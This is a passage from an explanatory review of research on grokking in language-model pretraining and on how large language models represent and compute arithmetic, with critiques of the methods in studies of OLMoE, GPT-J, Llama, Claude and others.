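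The timing is also imprecise. Checkpoints are 120,000 steps apart, so a measured delay of one interval could be anything from almost zero to almost 240,000 steps. Some question groups are probably also very small. The paper reports 10,000 test questions per subject, but its code benchmark, HumanEval+, has only 164 problems.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* raises two further objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned every copy before testing it, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone caused the improvement. They also defined grokking using training loss, without a held-out set for comparison.

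### Changes in expert routing

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues used the router's choices to look for changes inside the model after the loss had settled. They defined two measures:

- **Pathway distance** compares two samples. For each layer, the researchers list the experts with the most routing weight until the list covers 70% of the total. They then count the edits that turn one sample's lists into the other's. If one sample uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer and the other uses 3, 8 and 5, that layer adds one edit.
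- **Pathway consistency** describes how smoothly the routing of a single sample changes from one layer to the next. It compares the averages of the vectors that the router uses to score the experts.

After the loss settled, pathway distance between samples on the same subject fell, which means similar texts increasingly used the same experts. It fell most steeply in the early layers and rose in the last one. The distance between maths and code samples did not fall steadily.

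Both measures tracked benchmark scores closely. Across the four subjects, the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. The correlation for training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. Li and colleagues therefore propose the routing measures as a low-compute way to monitor generalisation without running benchmarks.

These correlations probably rest on only four to six checkpoints per subject, because Li and colleagues left out those from before benchmark scores began their sustained rise. The paper doesn't give the number, but it reports rank correlations of 0.9487, 0.9747 and 0.9856, which are exactly what four, five and six points give when the rankings agree perfectly except for one tie. With so few points, anything that changes steadily during training will correlate strongly with a steadily rising score. That includes the step number,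 which would be a better baseline than training loss.

The sign of pathway consistency is also a problem. The published formula gives smoother routing a lower value, but in the results a higher value counts as better. If the results used the formula as published, the correlations would mean that routing became more erratic as scores improved. More likely, the plotted measure has the opposite sign to the formula.

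Li and colleagues found the same routing trends in a 55-million-parameter model that they trained on about 25 billion tokens and tested without fine-tuning. This partly answers the objection about fine-tuning, but only for the routing measures. They also proved a bound that links simpler routing to better generalisation. The proof assumes a fixed router, so it can't explain why routing changes during pretraining.

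### A follow-up using grammar

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* comes closer to the original comparison between training and held-out examples. Its models had 35 to 130 million parameters and were trained on about 200 million tokens of web text. At regular intervals, the researchers checked whether each model gave a higher probability to "Raymond is selling this sketch" than to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They called such a pair exposed if either key phrase (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") appeared word for word in the training text.

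Six of the benchmark's 67 grammar tests were suitable, because they were neither too easy nor too hard and had enough exposed pairs. In five of the six, accuracy reached 80% on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps earlier than on unexposed pairs. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long lags.

This is better evidence of a lag than the OLMoE study provides, but memorised phrases may not be the cause. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain common words, and models learn common words sooner. The researchers also counted exposure over the whole 2,000-step run, so a phrase could first appear after the model had already learned to judge the pair correctly. The models had probably also seen the same grammatical rules in other sentences. The researchers distinguish this lag from the long gap that follows many passes through the same data.

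### Earlier evidence

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found clear grokking on real text, but not in ordinary pretraining. They trained one-layer transformers to label film reviews as positive or negative, and made the starting weights ten times their usual size to delay generalisation. Accuracy on new reviews stayed near 50% until about step 350,000, then rose to about 87%. The rise began after about 2,100 passes through the 21,072 training reviews, in batches of 128.

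When Zhu and colleagues used a larger set of Yelp reviews, the delay disappeared with all the data and returned with only 10% of it. They suggest that grokking also happens in large language models but is hidden because the models learn so quickly from large datasets. The Yelp result is equally consistent with these models having no delay.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of text. To test copying, they showed the model 50 strings of random tokens, repeated the start of one, and checked whether the model copied the rest. The training loss settled after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy remained low until 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

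Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their training loss doesn't show the saturation seen in classical grokking, because it reflects many skills besides copying. They add that the benefit the model got from earlier text stopped growing after about 4,000 steps, long before the model could copy random strings well. This suggests that the model learned to use context in ordinary text well before it learned to copy unfamiliar strings. That delay is more like the late improvement on new sentence structures that Murty and colleagues found than the delay in modular addition.

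Induction heads, which do this kind of copying, form suddenly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much better language models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, as induction heads formed. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

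This change happens about 1% to 2% of the way through a large model's training, at the same time as the training loss drops faster than usual. It isn't grokking, because it doesn't come after the model has fitted its training data.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends on the batch size B and the context length C, the number of tokens the model reads at once. Induction heads begin to form after about

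$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training steps. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For the main set-up of Lv and colleagues, the formula gives about 780 steps, whereas their models needed around 38,000 to copy random strings well. Either reliable copying takes much longer to develop than the first induction heads, or the formula doesn't apply to their training settings.

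### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is closer than pretraining to the original experiments, because developers often train on a small dataset several times and can hold part of it out. To count as grokking, the improvement on held-out examples would have to come long after the model fitted its training examples. In one example, Zhu and colleagues trained a one-layer network from scratch on biomedical questions. They call this instruction tuning, which usually means fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, but because they trained the network from scratch, it isn't evidence about fine-tuning a language model.

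In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and receives rewards for good attempts. Its reward may stay low for a long time and then rise sharply, but this alone isn't grokking, because the model is still failing on its training problems while the reward is low. Grokking would require a period in which the model solved its training problems but failed on new ones.

### Can longer training make up for a shortage of text?

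The small grokking experiments give little reason to think that developers who run short of text can make up for it by training longer on the text they have. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 sums modulo 113, it generalised after about 3,500 steps. With 1,000 or 1,500 sums, it never reached 50% accuracy on new ones, as one would expect from circuit efficiency if those training sets were below the critical size.

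Above that size, longer training can replace some data, but it may need to be much longer. In Power and colleagues' permutation experiments, when data was already scarce, removing even a little more greatly lengthened training. The film-review network made 2,100 passes over its data, which would be impractical with trillions of tokens. The Yelp experiments are more encouraging, since using a tenth of the reviews lowered accuracy by only about 5%. But recognising a positive review is a simple task, so most of the 352,000 reviews may have been redundant.

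Repetition also can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain. A network can work out a sum missing from its training data because one rule produces the whole addition table, but it can't learn where a particular person was born from other people's biographies, however many times it reads them.

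## Do large language models do arithmetic the way small models do?

Large language models do arithmetic partly the way small models do. Those that read a number as a single token represent it with waves, as small networks do after grokking modular addition, but with periods that suit decimal notation. Researchers disagree about whether the models combine these waves through one procedure or many separate rules of thumb. Pretraining helps models handle longer inputs, but it doesn't remove every limit that theory predicts for transformers.

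### Slow waves and fast waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, so every answer was a single token. After training on 80% of the examples, the model got 99.74% of the test sums right.

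The logit lens shows what answer the model would have given after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the right one, so the model seems to estimate first and correct it later.

They then split each layer's scores for the possible answers into waves. Slow waves favour a broad range of numbers around the answer. Fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favour every number that leaves the right remainder. For 15 + 93 = 108, one layer favoured all even numbers and a later one favoured numbers ending in 8. To find out which parts of the model need which waves, the team removed them and measured accuracy again:

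| Waves removed | From attention layers | From layers of neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow (periods above about 10)** | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| **Fast (periods up to about 10)** | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The neuron layers mainly compute the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly compute the remainders. The model's mistakes fit this. Without slow waves in the neuron layers, it was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the units digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6.

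GPT-2-XL's Fourier features came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on the addition problems, it reached 94.44% accuracy but had no high-frequency features, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 53.95%, but with frozen embeddings from a pretrained model it reached 100% on all five random seeds.

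Small transformers, by contrast, discover waves on their own when they learn modular addition. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Modular sums wrap round, so a circular representation suits them, whereas a network can approximate an ordinary sum by moving along a line. The grokking runs also continued under strong weight decay long after the models had fitted their data, and such training might eventually produce waves here too.

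The team found similar waves in two models that they prompted with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning. For closed models, they could examine only the answers. Every error by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was a multiple of 10, which the team takes as a hint of the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because forgetting a carry in column-by-column addition also produces an error that is a multiple of 10.

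### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The internal state for a number a was close to a combination of a straight line and four circles:

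$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

Here C is a fitted matrix that places these nine quantities in the model's much larger internal vector. Moving along a line while going round a circle traces a helix. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle, as in the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the positions in turns are:

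| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | Same position as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd numbers |
| **5** | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 | Multiples of 5 |
| **10** | 6/10 | 9/10 | 15/10 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| **100** | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Numbers ending in 95 |

All four periods divide 100, so the circles can't separate 95 from 195. The straight part of the helix can.

The frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network had no such meaning. With a prime modulus there are no round numbers, and networks can learn different frequencies. A language model, by contrast, learns from text in which people write numbers in base ten.

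Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching. At GPT-J's best layer, inserting the real state for a different first number raised the new answer's score by 8.34. Inserting the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The increase was 6.13 with a standard method that picks the nine directions in which the states vary most, and 3.09 with a polynomial.

They then traced the steps in GPT-J:

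1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position.
2. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
3. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the sums correctly. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. Nanda and colleagues' small network is understood more completely, since formulas could replace most of its neurons with hardly any effect on the loss.

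The second step is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that computation. They call the method the clock, although their evidence doesn't rule out a related method such as the pizza algorithm, which also starts by representing numbers as points on circles.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama3 on all four basic operations. Activation patching pointed to a few attention heads, which carry the numbers to the last position, and to the neurons, which compute the answer. When the researchers replaced everything else in Llama3-8B with average activity, these parts preserved 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on the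 right answer's score.

In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, and many of them follow a simple pattern. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another kind responds whenever the first number is even. Each neuron raises the right answer's score slightly, and together they usually make it the highest. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics".

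They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. That figure is a little high, because software compared each neuron with every rule and counted an overlap of just over 60% as a match. Switching off neurons gives better evidence. When all the neurons matched to one type of rule were switched off, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

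Problems the model got wrong matched more of these neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its errors don't seem to come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on those problems, because some of them respond too weakly or fail to respond when they should.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The rules accumulated gradually between step 23,000 and step 143,000. At every stage, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero, so there was no sign of the switch from an older mechanism to a newer one that occurs in grokking. However, step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint that did arithmetic well, and a switch could have happened before then.

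### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, which follows how internal features affect one another and the output. For 36 + 59, they found separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit. An online review of the paper describes a feature that works like a lookup-table entry. It is active for inputs ending in 6 and 9, and favours answers ending in 5.

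If the first path narrows the answer to between 90 and 99 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. GPT-2-XL's slow and fast waves have much the same two roles. Tracing a sum shows a route the model takes, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour that route explains, so the result can't be compared with the percentages from the other studies.

### Where the accounts conflict

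A wave and a narrow rule can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron's input might follow a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5. If the neuron is active only near the peaks, it looks like a rule for sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. A slow wave looks like a rule for a range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues don't dispute the waves, but call them a partial view of a more complex mechanism.

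The percentages don't answer the question either, because they measure different things. The 96% shows that the researchers found the right parts of the model, and the 91% shows that most of the important neurons have a recognisable pattern. Only the 75% measures how well a model performs when formulas replace its neurons' inputs.

Researchers still disagree about whether the model builds a single intermediate result. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J forms one representation of the sum, which later layers use, whereas Nikankin and colleagues attribute the answer to many unconnected rules that each contribute separately. The first account has good support for addition in GPT-J. In some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum preserved more of the information needed for the answer than 27 directions taken from the data. The support was weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

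Narrow rules may describe other operations better. When GPT-J divided by 5 or multiplied by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions taken from the data. Researchers could test the two accounts on addition by inserting the helix for a different sum and checking whether the neurons for size and for the last digit all change together.

Neither account describes column addition, and both mostly concern numbers that fit in one token. A model that splits 8,331 into several tokens, or reads each digit separately, also has to line up digits and pass on carries. Most of the small addition networks face that problem, so studies of one-token sums can't show whether large models solve it the same way.

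### Borrowing length from another task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, small transformers could add numbers longer than those in their addition training if they were also trained on a related task, such as subtraction, at the greater length. Training them to copy the first of the two numbers at that length did not help. Long inputs alone are therefore not enough, and the second task has to involve similar steps.

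The effect also appeared outside arithmetic. Networks trained to search mazes of up to 32 points could search larger ones once they had also been trained to find shortest paths in mazes of up to 64 points. The results varied widely across five random seeds. In the addition experiments, the benefit was greatest when the related task's examples were at most about twice as long as the sums.

Rotary encoding, which did worst in Nevermann and Gros's copying test, worked better here than no positional encoding. A ranking of encodings from networks trained on one task may therefore not hold for models that learn many tasks at once.

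The researchers then fine-tuned SmolLM-360M, a 360-million-parameter language model from Hugging Face. Training on related tasks again extended addition to longer numbers, and the copying control again did not. They also fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM saved between steps 160,000 and 2.56 million of its pretraining. The later the checkpoint, the better it handled sums and mazes larger than those it was fine-tuned on.

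Before fine-tuning, SmolLM got almost no reversed sums right and the maze symbols were new to it, so it had not simply learned these tasks from text. Ordinary text might instead teach a more general skill, such as finding and copying something from far back in the input. SmolLM was already good at copying strings longer than those in its fine-tuning data, which fits this idea, but the study didn't identify the skill responsible.

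### Limits that survive pretraining

Small transformers can be predicted to extend a task to longer inputs if the task has a program in C-RASP, a language of counting programs. A model with far more layers and training data might also manage tasks that have no such program. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten tasks in which a model had to copy a string or find a given token in it and return that token's neighbour. Six of the tasks have a C-RASP program. The other four are copying a string with repeated tokens, forwards or backwards, and returning the left or right neighbour of a token's last occurrence.

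Veitsman and colleagues first prompted Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with strings of up to 50 tokens. The results didn't match the theory. The models copied strings with repeated tokens forwards almost perfectly, but did badly at finding the neighbour of a token's first occurrence, even though that task has a program. They were also better at returning the token on the right than the one on the left, although the theory treats the two directions alike. The researchers attribute this to induction heads, which look up what came next and grow stronger with pretraining on text.

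The predicted weakness appeared when the models had to copy longer strings, of about 500 tokens of randomised Latin filler text. Almost all the errors began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places.

For a stricter test, the team fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and evaluated it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. It was perfect on all six tasks that have a program, but its accuracy dropped on all four that don't. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

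That closely matches the theory, although it comes from one model and includes only runs whose training loss reached zero. It is also compatible with the SmolLM results, since pretraining can raise the length at which a method fails without producing one that works at every length. None of the ten tasks was arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prediction that plain addition won't generalise to longer numbers holds for pretrained models.

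### Learning order and longer word problems

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, on their sums of four numbers, it learned the highest digits first, as their small networks had. Networks of 20 million and 100 million parameters trained from scratch did the same. So neither pretraining on text nor a hundredfold increase in size made the models learn the digits in the order people add them, from lowest to highest.

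They also tested ten open language models for a weakness they had seen in small sorting networks, which sometimes combined pieces of two numbers into a new one. They added one to six clauses to 50 school word problems, and each clause gave another quantity to include in the total. All ten models made more mistakes as the problems got longer, often leaving out a quantity or counting one twice.

Some decline is unavoidable, though. A model that handled each extra clause correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would lose about 11% of its accuracy after six extra clauses. The errors resemble those of the sorting networks, but unless the decline is compared with such a baseline, it is weak evidence of a common cause.

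### Multiplication, with and without working

Qiu and colleagues give scores for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They asked 100 questions for each operation and length, in the form "What's the answer of a × b?" The percentages of correct answers were:

| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| **Subtraction** | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
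| **Multiplication** | 99 | 82 | 43 | 13 | 5 |
| **Division** | 94 | 58 | 29 | 6 | 0 |

With only 100 questions, a score of 13% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 8% and 21%. The gap between addition and multiplication is much too large to be chance. Multiplication is also much harder than addition for small networks.

These figures are history and can't stand in for the models of 2026. The question also neither asked for working nor forbade it, which matters because a model can produce a product in three quite different ways:

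- **At once.** The first token of the answer has to come from a single pass through the layers. This is the condition under which Bai and colleagues' ordinary network failed on four-digit numbers.
- **After written reasoning.** The model can write down partial products and add them step by step, so no single pass has to do everything. It still has to get every step right.
- **With code.** The model writes a short program and a computer multiplies exactly. The remaining risk is miscopying the numbers into the program. If the copying errors that Veitsman and colleagues found in filler text also affect digits, very long numbers would be the most vulnerable.

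A model could fail using the first method and be nearly perfect using the other two, so an accuracy figure for a current model means little unless the test specifies which method the model had to use.

The 2023 scores were a poor basis for forecasting progress in advanced mathematics, because a system that could not multiply two four-digit numbers was not necessarily far from research mathematics. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI declared Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models now score too well for it to separate them. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark and consists of research-level problems.

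Solving research problems and multiplying long numbers require different abilities. A hard proof or calculation may need many ideas but few long multiplications, and a model can write at length before it answers. The failure of Bai and colleagues' small network is useful evidence about training, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a larger model can do with written steps or tools. Likewise, solving research problems doesn't prove that a model can multiply five-digit numbers without intermediate steps.

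### What carries over so far

| Finding in small networks | Evidence from larger models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Networks represent numbers as positions on circles | Found in several models, with periods that suit decimal numbers | Confirmed for one-token numbers |
| Networks combine the circles with trigonometric identities | GPT-J forms a helix for the sum, by unknown steps | Open |
| A rule replaces memorised answers late in training | Pythia-6.9B's rules built up gradually from step 23,000 | Not found, but earlier steps not examined |
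| Long practice on a related task extends addition | Same effect in SmolLM-360M | Confirmed in one model |
| C-RASP predicts which tasks extend to longer inputs | Correct for ten copying and retrieval tasks in a fine-tuned GPT-2 | Confirmed there, not tested on arithmetic |
| Networks learn the highest digits of a sum first | Same order in Pythia-1B | Confirmed in one model |
| The middle digits of a product are the hardest | GPT-4's scores fell with length, but they cover only whole answers | Not tested |

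These comparisons also don't measure the effect of the random seed. Small networks trained identically except for the seed can differ in whether they grok and in how far their addition generalises to longer numbers. The studies of GPT-J, Llama and Claude each describe released models, not sets of models pretrained with different seeds. A second GPT-J, pretrained on the same text with a different seed, might rely on other neurons or divide the computation between its layers differently.
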